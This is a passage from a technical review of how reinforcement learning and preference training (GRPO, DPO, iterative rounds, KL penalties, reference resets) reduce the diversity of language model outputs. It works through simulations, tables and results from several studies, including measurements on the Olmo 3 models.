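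Suppose GRPO draws K answers to a prompt. A correct answer with probability π appears K × π times on average, and each appearance raises its probability by the same amount. GRPO therefore reinforces the more common of two correct answers more often, which makes it even more common in the next batch. In Lochab and colleagues' model, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities grows at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities.

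Under this rule, diversity can drop either after a delay or quickly from the start. Suppose two correct answers begin with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the push per sample stays constant. One unit of time in the table is how long the log-ratio would take to grow by 1 if the leading answer had nearly all the probability.

| Time | Share of the leading answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
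| 0 | 55% | 1.99 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.93 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 95% | 1.23 |
| 8 | 99.2% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.01 |

Diversity falls little at first, and most of the loss comes between times 2 and 8. A model that begins at 80/20 starts at the third row, where the decline is already steep, so its diversity would fall quickly from the start. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how uneven the model was before training.

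Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained a simple policy with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each setting with five random seeds. The correct outputs started in three different proportions.

| Starting ratio of the correct answers | Result after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The first answer won in all five runs; effective number about 1.2 |
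| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The first answer won in all five runs; effective number about 1.4 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One answer won in every run: the first in three, the second in one and the third in one |

Runs that started with unequal answer probabilities collapsed faster, as the simple model predicts. Even when the probabilities started equal, some answers appeared more often than others in the first batches by chance, and training amplified the difference. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so accuracy alone would not have shown the collapse.

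Lochab and colleagues call the last stage irreversible. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, it rarely appears in a batch, so training has little chance to reinforce it. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of batches, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in less than 1%. Recovery is therefore very unlikely in a run of normal length, but not impossible, and a real language model can also recover an answer through what it learns from other prompts.

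When all K answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the prompt no longer contributes to the update. A model that becomes reliable quickly may therefore stop losing diversity before it converges completely on one answer.

Experiments with language models support the basic mechanism. Lochab and colleagues changed GRPO to give rarer correct answers more of the credit, and trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for two epochs. Average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Pass@1 was about the same in two models and two points lower in the third. These are final scores, so they do not show whether diversity collapsed gradually or suddenly in the ordinary runs.

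*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports the sharpest drop in a tracked run. A Qwen model that had gone through 5.8 epochs of SFT started GRPO with very little entropy. Between steps 50 and 200, its pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6% and its token entropy from 0.013 to 0.005 nats. The paper attributes this to a vicious circle in which low entropy leads to groups of answers that are all wrong. The answers in such a group all get the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from them, stagnates and deteriorates further.

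This collapse is weak evidence of a sudden loss of diversity. Pass@1 fell from 8.5% to 2.0% over the same steps, proportionally more than pass@10, so a general loss of skill could explain both drops. Pass@10 also partly recovered, to 33.1% by step 400, so learning had not stopped permanently. A DeepSeek model trained with identical GRPO settings never entered the cycle.

### Does DPO follow the same course?

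Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, predict a different course for each of three algorithms. The first is STaR, in which a model generates solutions and then trains on those that are correct. They describe how the ratio between two correct answers, a and b, should change on average:

| Method | Change in the log of p(a)/p(b) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
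| STaR | Grows with the gap between p(a) and p(b) | The commoner answer takes over |
| GRPO | None | Proportions stay the same, apart from random drift |
| DPO | Moves towards zero | The answers become equally likely |

A simulation with 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct, illustrated this over 5,000 steps and five seeds. STaR collapsed almost at once. GRPO took about 4,700 steps to settle on one solution with batches of 16 samples, and had not settled by the end with batches of 64, because larger batches have less sampling noise and so drift more slowly. DPO spread its probability across the correct strategies early in the run.

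This prediction for GRPO conflicts with that of Lochab and colleagues, for whom GRPO behaves much like STaR does here. They disagree because their equations convert an update into a change in probability differently. Lochab and colleagues apply the gradient to the scores from which a softmax computes the probabilities, so the update to each answer's score is multiplied by that answer's current probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a different geometry that cancels this factor, so equally rewarded answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Updates to a language model's weights follow neither rule exactly. The difference affects the shape of the decline in diversity because a self-reinforcing process accelerates, whereas collapse from random drift is not tied to any particular stage of training.

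The prediction for DPO is harder to accept. The simulation assumes that rare correct answers grow faster, because it sets the score that drives a correct answer's growth to the negative logarithm of its probability. This assumption has some basis, since the DPO loss pushes less on a preferred answer once its margin over the rejected one is large. But DPO measures that margin relative to the reference model, so the push does not fade just because an answer was already common. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) instead derives that standard DPO keeps two correct answers in the same ratio as in the reference model, which agrees with the exact solution of the penalized objective when rewards are equal.

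Measured results match neither prediction. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Before DPO training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The training pairs contrasted correctly formatted outputs with incorrectly formatted ones, so every valid person counted as equally good. Diversity fell after training, although the names should have become more varied if DPO equalized good answers, or stayed about as varied if it preserved their ratios.

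Diversity fell more when the model generated new training pairs as it learned than when the pairs were fixed in advance. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that online training is prone to collapse because a less diverse model produces less diverse training data. Lochab and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which common answers appear more often and so receive more reinforcement. A fixed dataset also contains more common names than rare ones, but their share does not grow during training.

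The choice of preference pairs made a large difference. Lanchantin and colleagues' alternative to DPO uses the same loss but marks rare valid outputs as preferred and common valid ones as rejected, and it adds some pairs that teach the format. In the online setting, it increased diversity by up to 30% over the untrained model. So whether the DPO loss increases or reduces diversity depends on which outputs the pairs contrast.

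This experiment cannot show how diversity declines during DPO training. Lanchantin and colleagues checked the models every 50 steps, but their final evaluation used one checkpoint, chosen by format reward. The Olmo 3 measurements and Liu's study of Zephyr likewise compare models only before and after the DPO stage. Without several diversity measurements within a run, we can't tell whether ordinary DPO causes a steady decline or an early drop.

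*ECHO* provides the best evidence of an abrupt change in preference training, since it correctly predicted roughly when a new run would collapse. But its loss ranks lists of answers instead of pairs, and the model ended up repeating an obscure token. That kind of breakdown may follow a different course from that of a working chat model gradually settling on fewer good answers.

### Long runs that aim to preserve diversity

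Supporters of prolonged reinforcement learning dispute that longer training must narrow a model. ProRL (2025), the best-known example of this approach, keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and resets the optimizer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this addresses the tendency of standard RLVR to stall after a few hundred steps. By then the policy has moved so far from a fixed reference that the penalty dominates the objective and suppresses useful learning.

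Supporters say that runs with reference resets raise pass@k instead of lowering it. If so, something other than the resets is probably preserving diversity. Resets let the model keep learning, but each one removes the pull towards the original model, and for fixed rewards, repeated rounds at one β have the same optimum as a single round at a smaller β.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which presents prolonged training as a way to unlock diverse reasoning, uses two other measures to prevent entropy collapse. The first is a change to clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%, and beyond 60% for one that starts at 50%. Raising the upper limit lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more in each update. The researchers found that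 this helped retain entropy and reduced premature collapse.

The second measure removes problems that the model always solves or never solves, because GRPO learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that, for pass@256, it is better to remove only the problems that the model always solves. Skipping those should protect diversity, but in their test, the problems with no successes were the only ones that raised pass@256 above its starting level. They could use those problems because their version of training still penalizes the answers when all eight are wrong.

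Chen and colleagues' standard run had no KL penalty and no resets, and it repeated the same 7,500 problems 20 times, so it does not refute the case for prolonged training. Their counts are also consistent with both views, because the model became able to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number. A longer run on new, harder problems could change that balance. A fair test would compare runs with and without the resets, the wider clipping range and the problem filter, and measure pass@256 throughout training.

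### How the measure changes the shape

A smooth change can look abrupt in one score and gradual in another. Suppose a model solves a problem by a rare method, and training halves that method's probability at regular intervals.

| Probability of success | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 48.7% | 100.0% |
| 4% | 27.9% | 100.0% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92.4% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 72.3% |
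| 0.25% | 2.0% | 47.3% |
| 0.125% | 1.0% | 27.4% |

The logarithm of the probability falls linearly as training continues. Pass@8 falls fastest at the start and then levels off, while pass@256 barely changes for two intervals and then drops by 52 points over the next three. A reader could easily mistake that drop for a phase transition.

Chen and colleagues' W-RF run shows a hint of such a delay. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, pass@256 was 96.2% before training, 96.6% at epoch 5, 96.0% at epoch 10 and 94.4% at epoch 20. Most of the decline came in the second half of training, when less than a fifth of the summed learning rate remained. However, the last two checkpoints differ by only eight problems, so this evidence is only suggestive.

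Diversity can fall without any change in entropy. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies flow-based generators, which turn random noise into outputs such as images. A preset noise schedule fixes their policy entropy, so it stayed constant during training while the samples became less diverse. Language models have no such schedule, and their entropy usually does fall, but it can still be a poor guide to diversity. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models, adding an entropy bonus to GRPO lowered the average share of distinct equations among correct solutions from 0.182 to 0.154. This may be partly because an entropy bonus rewards variety among wrong answers as much as among right ones.

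Averaging over prompts also hides abrupt changes. In the two-answer example, a prompt that starts near an even split keeps its variety for a while and then loses most of it quickly. If thousands of prompts lose their variety at different times, their average diversity declines smoothly. To detect the sudden losses, researchers would have to follow the same prompts across checkpoints and sample enough answers to see the rare ones disappear.

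## What do repeated rounds of preference training do to diversity?

Repeated rounds of preference training usually make a model's answers more alike, although choosing the training pairs carefully can prevent this. In theory, the loss of diversity depends on whether developers replace the reference policy between rounds, because replacing it has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. The main experiments that measured diversity after each round used mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, so they are only indirect evidence about training on human preferences.

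### The steps of a round

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, describe a typical procedure. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then ran up to six rounds of DPO. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model writes 10 or 50 solutions to each training problem.
2. A program marks a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one.
3. The researchers pair correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to five pairs per problem, and skip problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong.
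4. The model trains on these pairs, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

With learned preferences, people or a reward model would choose the better answers in the second step. PPO and GRPO draw new samples throughout training, so the boundary between rounds matters less for them unless developers change the reward model or reference policy.

Developers have to choose the reference policy before each new round. If they keep the original one, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point in every round. If they use the latest model, as Qin and colleagues did, the penalty limits only how far the model moves within a round.

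*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies replacing the reference model with the same argument behind ProRL's resets, that the penalty for leaving a fixed reference eventually prevents further improvement. This argument fits RLHF better than DPO, whose loss has no separate penalty. In DPO, a pair influences training less once the margin between its two answers is wide, and a new reference resets that margin to zero.

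Some methods drop the reference policy, which saves memory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that models trained this way can degenerate by giving some outputs extreme probabilities. This evidence supports using a reference policy, but not necessarily keeping the original one.

### Why replacing the reference weakens the penalty

Write π₀ for the starting policy and πₜ for the policy after round t. If the reward r stays the same and each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the exact solution of the penalized objective gives

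πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) × exp( r(y)/β ).

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use this update as one of their examples of how a model can learn from its own scored outputs. After two rounds, the starting policy has been multiplied by exp(r/β) twice, which is the same as multiplying it once by exp(2r/β). After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( T × r(y)/β ) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/(β/T) ).

This is the optimal policy for one round at β/T. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimal policy as one round at β = 0.02. If developers keep the original reference instead, every round has the same optimum, and further rounds change nothing once the policy has reached it.

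The table applies this to the earlier four-answer example at β = 0.1.

| Rounds | Effective number, reference replaced | Effective number, original reference kept | KL distance from the original policy (nats) | KL distance from the previous round's policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.99 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.99 | 0.66 | 0.004 |

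The two distance columns apply when the reference is replaced. A developer who logs only the distance from the current reference would see it shrink almost to nothing, even as the model loses its last alternatives to answer A. KL divergence is not additive across rounds, so the distances within rounds do not add up to the total. To measure how far the model has moved from the original policy, the developer has to keep a copy of that policy and compare against it.

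The same thing happens in DPO. At β = 0.1, a pair needs a margin of 22 nats to reach 90% confidence. After the reference changes, a pair that had reached that margin has to gain another 22 nats to return to 90%.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The reward rarely stays fixed. New samples get new labels, and developers may also retrain the reward model. The exponents then add up different rewards:

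π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( (r₁(y) + … + r_T(y))/β ).

A preference that appears in every round still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of T. Retraining the reward model could therefore protect some good answers from an accidental disadvantage, but not from a consistent bias against them.

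Rounds are also usually too short for the policy to reach its optimum. Qin and colleagues trained at a very low learning rate on 10,000 to 30,000 pairs per round in batches of 64, or roughly 160 to 470 steps. Six such rounds probably moved the model much less than the formula implies.

Sampling can reduce diversity even when the rewards are equal. Many procedures draw their training samples at a temperature below 1, which favours common answers, and some then train the model to imitate the correct ones. Suppose a model splits 60/40 between two correct single-token answers, and each round trains it to match samples drawn at a temperature of 0.75. If it matches them exactly, the leading answer's share rises to 63% after one round and 85% after five, even though the labels don't favour it. A single long run on the first set of samples would stop at 63%, so in this case the further rise comes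 from repeating the rounds.

This calculation applies to imitation, not to DPO, which learns from the contrast between two answers. But DPO also depends on sampling, because an answer the model never samples can't become the preferred one in a pair. Such an answer may stay rare in all later rounds.

### Diversity after each round

Wu, Li and Liu (*Progress or Regress?*, 2024) compared three ways of training a model repeatedly on its own answers. Iterative SFT trains the model to imitate its correct answers, iterative DPO trains it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a combined method alternates between the two. All three start with ordinary SFT on the dataset's own solutions, which counts as the first round.

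The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets covering common-sense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. In each round, the model generated 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75. The DPO rounds used β = 0.3, and the paper does not state whether the reference model changed between rounds. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B rose from 61.8% after the first round to a peak of 68.9% with iterative SFT, 71.0% with iterative DPO and 72.8% with the combined method.

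Diversity fell over the rounds under all three methods. Wu and colleagues measured it in Mistral-7B's answers using distinct n-grams, sentence-embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three scores declined among both correct and incorrect answers. Llama-2-70B also lost diversity over five rounds of the combined method on GSM8K, so the effect was not limited to small models.

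Part of the decline in the scores for distinct n-grams and distinct equations may be an artefact, because both are ratios that tend to fall as a set of answers grows. As accuracy rises, more of the 50 answers to each problem are correct, so the score for correct answers would drop somewhat even if the model's style of solution stayed the same. But the set of incorrect answers shrinks, which should raise its score, and that score fell too. Embedding distance is an average over pairs and does not have this problem. The loss of diversity is therefore probably real, though the ratios may overstate it for correct answers.

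Iterative DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than iterative SFT. The DPO loss may not be the reason, because the two methods also differed in how much they trained the model. For Mistral-7B, each SFT round ran for three epochs and each DPO round for one, and SFT used ten times the learning rate. SFT also imitates samples drawn at a low temperature, which can narrow the model's outputs as described above.

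Wu and colleagues also took the problems that a later model solved and the first-round model had failed, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. This suggests that the later rounds mostly made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, as one would expect from a process that reweights existing answers.

Qin and colleagues found a similar decline in their standard DPO procedure, which replaced the reference policy each round and used β = 0.4. Diversity fell consistently over six rounds on both GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The loss was greater on easier problems. Among correct answers, diversity fell by 43.8% on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, compared with 19.7% on those it solved less than 20% of the time. This fits Chen and colleagues' account of overtraining in RLVR.

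The decline was also steeper when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem instead of 10, even though more samples should contain more variety. This may be because, with 50 attempts, more problems have at least one right and one wrong solution, and more of them can supply all five pairs. That would mean more training steps per round, so this comparison doesn't show that taking more samples is harmful in itself.

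### Imperfect labels and pass@k

Song and colleagues tested repeated rounds of filtered self-training rather than DPO. In each round, the model writes solutions, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model trains on the accepted ones. In their main experiments, the model was its own verifier, writing a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect.

With Qwen-1.5 7B on both GSM8K and MATH, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. Filtering also stopped helping after two or three rounds on GSM8K, because the answers the model accepted were by then hardly more accurate than its answers as a whole.

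The researchers then changed the verifier. Pass@k at large k still fell when they used Qwen-1.5 72B, a much stronger but still fallible model, though not when they used the correct labels. They conclude that it fell because the model gradually concentrated on wrong answers that the verifier had accepted.

The verifier's mistakes matter more with each round. If it accepts an answer with probability a, one round of ideal filtered training multiplies that answer's probability by a, before rescaling, and T rounds multiply it by a^T. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. Suppose also that the verifier accepts the wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct one 50% of the time, perhaps because the correct answer uses an unusual method.

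| | Probability of the correct answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 96% |
| After five rounds | 0.28% | 16% |

In the ideal case of correct labels, a is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The first round removes the wrong answers, and later rounds change nothing because any power of 1 is still 1. With the penalized objective, by contrast, small differences in reward accumulate over repeated rounds.

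The other two studies used correct labels and still found a loss of diversity. Their results differ from Song and colleagues' mainly because the studies used different measures. A model can lose most of its ways of solving a problem without any fall in pass@k. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts stayed stable over the rounds, while wording and meaning became less varied. Correct labels seem to protect the model's ability to find an answer, but not the variety of its solutions.

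That protection has limits. GSM8K is an easy test, and Chen and colleagues' 2026 RLVR run lost several points of pass@256 on harder problems, even though a program checked every answer. The models in the round-by-round studies date from 2023 and 2024, so losses in current models may differ in size.

### Choosing more varied pairs

Qin and colleagues designed DIVE to prevent the loss by changing which solutions go into the pairs. It keeps the solutions from all earlier rounds in a shared pool, so the model can still learn from answers it no longer produces. It also chooses solutions from the pool one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases the diversity of the chosen set.

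Selecting for diversity alone reduced accuracy, probably because it favoured strange, low-quality solutions. So before selecting for diversity, the researchers removed the solutions whose embeddings were most unlike the rest. The table shows each method's results from its best round, with 50 samples per problem.

| | Distinct n-grams, correct answers | Embedding distance, correct answers | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
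|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard rounds | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, shared pool only | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| GSM8K, selection only | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K, both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, standard rounds | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, both | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

On GSM8K, the full DIVE method raised both diversity scores by more than 40% over the standard procedure, and selection accounted for most of the gain. On MATH, the gains were 13% and 20%. These figures come from each method's best round, which may differ, so they may not compare models after equal amounts of training. The round-by-round curves are better evidence, and they show diversity falling under the standard procedure but holding steady or rising under DIVE, so the gap widened during training.

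Qin and colleagues selected solutions using the two scores in the table, which could make the improvement look larger than it is. However, the method also did better on measures not used in selection, including two stronger embedding models and the number of distinct sequences of equations. The benefit of the extra variety is less clear. On MATH, the full method solved slightly fewer problems in 50 attempts than the standard one, though it solved more when both used 10 samples per problem in training.

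### Changing the reference without new samples

Another experiment separates the choice of reference from the collection of new data. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, trained on fixed sets of preference pairs and updated the reference policy along the way. A "hard" update replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps. A "soft" update mixes the two sets of weights at every step:

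new reference = α × current policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

At α = 0, this is ordinary DPO. At any higher value, the reference model moves toward the policy, so a soft update slows the policy's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit how far it can eventually drift.

The researchers updated the reference model to reduce overoptimization, in which quality declines as the trained model moves away from its reference. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often fall together, which moves probability to outputs outside the dataset. The researchers suspect that this is hard to reverse because the training signal is weak when the margin between the two answers is wide. Updating the reference resets that margin. In a small simulation with 100 random seeds, DPO increased the probability of outputs outside the dataset, while both methods of updating the reference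 reduced it.

The method often improved quality in language models too. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B after SFT rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7% with a hard update every 32 steps. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version, from 40.3% to 42.8%. The figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper whose set-up the researchers copied.

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured diversity only as part of a trade-off with quality. For Pythia-2.8B on a dialogue dataset, they varied β and plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against Self-BLEU, a measure of diversity. They report that models with an updated reference had higher quality at the same level of diversity. This does not mean that updating preserved diversity, because those models reached their best quality at larger KL distances from the SFT model, and the plot against Self-BLEU looked much like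 the plot against KL distance. At a given β, they may well have been less diverse than models trained with ordinary DPO.

The experiment also shows a limit of the β/T rule. The researchers report that ordinary DPO with a smaller β did worse than updating the reference, even though they tried a range of values, which implies that updating does more than lower β. The rule describes where training would end if every stage converged, but an update in the middle of a real run also changes which pairs still influence training and how strongly.

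### Are rounds more than extra steps?

A further round adds training steps, uses data from the updated model and sometimes replaces the reference model. Any of these could explain the declines in diversity that Wu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues observed, since neither study compared many short rounds with one long round of the same total length. Some of the loss would probably have occurred in a single long run.

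But there is reasonable evidence that the new data matters too. Qin and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the pool from 10 solutions per problem in the first round to 60 in the sixth. One kept the solutions from earlier rounds, and the other drew the whole pool from the current model each round. Both used the same selection method and limit of five pairs per problem. Keeping the old solutions gave higher diversity on every measure and took 60 samples per problem in total, rather than 210. Later models had apparently lost solutions that extra sampling could not easily bring back. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO reduced diversity more when the model kept generating new pairs than when the pairs were fixed.

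Neither result rules out KL distance as the explanation. Fresh data might move a model further from its starting point, and ruling this out would require comparing models at equal distance. The cleanest test would use four runs with the same number of steps and pairs, one for each combination of fixed or fresh samples and original or latest reference. Measuring each run's diversity and its distance from the original policy would show how much each choice contributes to any loss of diversity.

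On current evidence, the number of rounds is a poor predictor of how much diversity a model will lose. Six rounds reduced diversity under the standard procedure but not under DIVE, though both used the same model, β and rule for replacing the reference. The choice of training answers seems to matter more than the number of rounds.

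## Why does the same setting cost some models more diversity than others?

The effect of a given β or training length seems to depend largely on how varied the model's answers are when training starts, and on whether the reward favours answers that are already common. The best evidence comes from the Olmo 3 models, which Karouzos and colleagues measured after each stage of training. Some were trained with no KL penalty and stayed almost as diverse as the base model. But the models differ in more than their starting points, so this is not a controlled comparison.

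### Three lines of training

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, consisting of one base model and three lines of models trained from it. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The third line, RL-Zero, has six variants trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

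The 15 tasks include summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions on contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 outputs, removed any reasoning and measured the embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
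|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The first two lines are not independent, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT. Training on data from a wider range of sources then raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Instruct therefore had much more diversity than Think at the start of DPO, and it lost much more during DPO.

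### A narrow model has less to lose

How much diversity a model loses depends partly on its starting probabilities. In the exact solution of the penalized objective, if one of two answers has a reward advantage of three times β, its odds rise to about 20 times their starting value.

| Reference policy | Better answer | Effective number before | Effective number at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Either | 2.00 | 1.21 |
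| 95/5 | The common one | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 95/5 | The rare one | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The same β and reward gap greatly reduce the first policy's diversity, slightly reduce the second's, and increase the model's diversity in the third case. This could explain why DPO raised Instruct's diversity on GSM8K by 21 points.

The results for individual tasks fit this account. In the Instruct line, SFT had removed less than a quarter of the diversity on six tasks, and DPO then removed 45 points on average. On seven others, SFT had removed more than 45%, and DPO removed only 8 points. DPO also removed a larger share of the diversity left after SFT in the first group, about half compared with a fifth in the second. All these figures come from a single DPO run, so β, the learning rate and the number of steps were the same for every task. But the training data may resemble some tasks more than others, and measurement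 error in the SFT scores would also create some of this pattern.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO changes a collapsed model little because the preferred and rejected answers are both close to the model's most likely output, which makes the updates small. This is doubtful for the Think line. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the answers came from other models, with a strong Qwen model writing the preferred answers and a weak one writing the rejected answers. The DPO margin also starts at zero for every pair, so all pairs begin with the same weight in the loss, however little the model's outputs vary.

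### Other differences between the lines

Think had less diversity to lose than Instruct before DPO, but that cannot fully explain why it lost less. DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. The two models' training settings also differed.

| DPO stage, 7B models | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5 | 5 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
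| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 260,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00000008 | 0.000001 |

Instruct was trained on 1.7 times as many pairs, at 12.5 times the learning rate. If the batch sizes and schedules were alike, its learning rate summed over all training steps was about 22 times as high. Collapse tracked this sum in *ECHO*, so much of the gap between 4 and 23 points could come from the amount of training. Instruct's data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

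A β of 5 is on a different scale from the default of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used, so the larger number doesn't necessarily mean a stricter penalty. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the earlier Olmo 2 recipe paired this value with a version of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length. When both answers in a pair are 500 tokens long, a β of 5 corresponds to 0.01 in ordinary DPO, and when both are 10,000 tokens long, it corresponds to 0.0005. Assuming Olmo 3 kept this loss, the same β allowed a much larger total change in Think's long reasoning than in Instruct's short answers.

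Starting diversity explains even less about the reinforcement learning stage. Before this stage, Think had 34% of the base model's diversity and Instruct had 39%, yet diversity then rose in one and fell in the other. Instruct trained on more prompts (about 172,000 compared with 105,000), and a larger share of them were general chat (29% compared with 20%). A language model scored each chat answer between 0 and 1, so one good answer can score higher than another.

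One task, GSM8K, also accounts for much of Instruct's decline. Diversity on GSM8K fell by 37 points during reinforcement learning, more than reversing its increase during DPO. Without GSM8K, the average decline would be about 2 points instead of 5.

Reasoning might also affect how varied the final answers are, so Karouzos and colleagues tested the Think models without it. They conclude that diversity did not recover, which is true for most tasks, but the final model's diversity scores for summarization roughly doubled, for instance from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly errors.

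### Training without a KL penalty

The Olmo 3 developers removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning to allow freer updates, and found that this led to neither over-optimization nor unstable training. During Think's reinforcement learning, the KL distance from the starting model grew, but semantic diversity rose slightly. Without a penalty, RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, and at least 71% on every task when averaged across its variants.

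RL-Zero kept its diversity without the penalty, so removing the penalty does not always cause collapse. Equal rewards for correct answers may have helped, but the diversity may also have survived because training changed the model's behaviour so little on these tests. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, and the six variants solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

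The type of reward may matter as well. The variant trained on following instructions kept an average of 99% of the base model's diversity, while the one trained on programming kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. The evidence is weak, because the instruction-following variant's average includes one programming test on which its diversity doubled. Without that test, its average would be about 93%, and the programming variant's would barely change.

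### More training steps

Two RL-Zero variants, labelled 3.1, were trained for more steps than the original mathematics and programming variants. The table shows the average Vendi score over all 15 tasks. This score is the effective number of distinct outputs out of 16.

| | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 3.45 | – |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 3.30 | 3.31 |
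| RL-Zero, programming | 3.16 | 3.26 |

Longer training did not reduce diversity in either pair. In the programming pair, it raised success in one attempt on HumanEval from 2.7% to 66.5%, while the Vendi score on that test fell only from 3.0 to 2.7, still above the base model's 2.5. Success on MBPP, another programming test, stayed at about 25%, so much of the HumanEval improvement may come from the model learning the expected answer format.

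The correct HumanEval programs, however, had a lower embedding distance after longer training (0.071) than those from the base model (0.123). Their structural variety barely differed (0.576 and 0.590) when measured by comparing syntax trees, which leave out much of the wording.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of duration, because the 3.1 runs also used a different loss calculation and raised the maximum answer length from about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, and each pair has only one model of each kind. The 32-billion-parameter Think model would allow a better test, since its developers released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and then continued the same run to 2,300. Its performance on mathematics and instruction following improved further, but the effect on its diversity is not known from Karouzos and colleagues' results, which cover only the 7B models.

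### Losing wrong answers and losing correct ones

Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding distance for all 16 answers and then for only the correct ones, to separate the loss of varied mistakes from the loss of variety among correct answers. They call the drop in distance among correct answers "genuine narrowing" and attribute the rest of the drop to quality control.

For the Think model on GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. Dividing the second drop by the first gives a narrowing share of 70%.

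The published shares combine several models, and the other columns apply the same division to the final scores of each line.

| Task | Published narrowing share | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4% | 95% | 91% |
| GSM8K and two MATH subjects | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP, programming | 38% | 65% | 62% |
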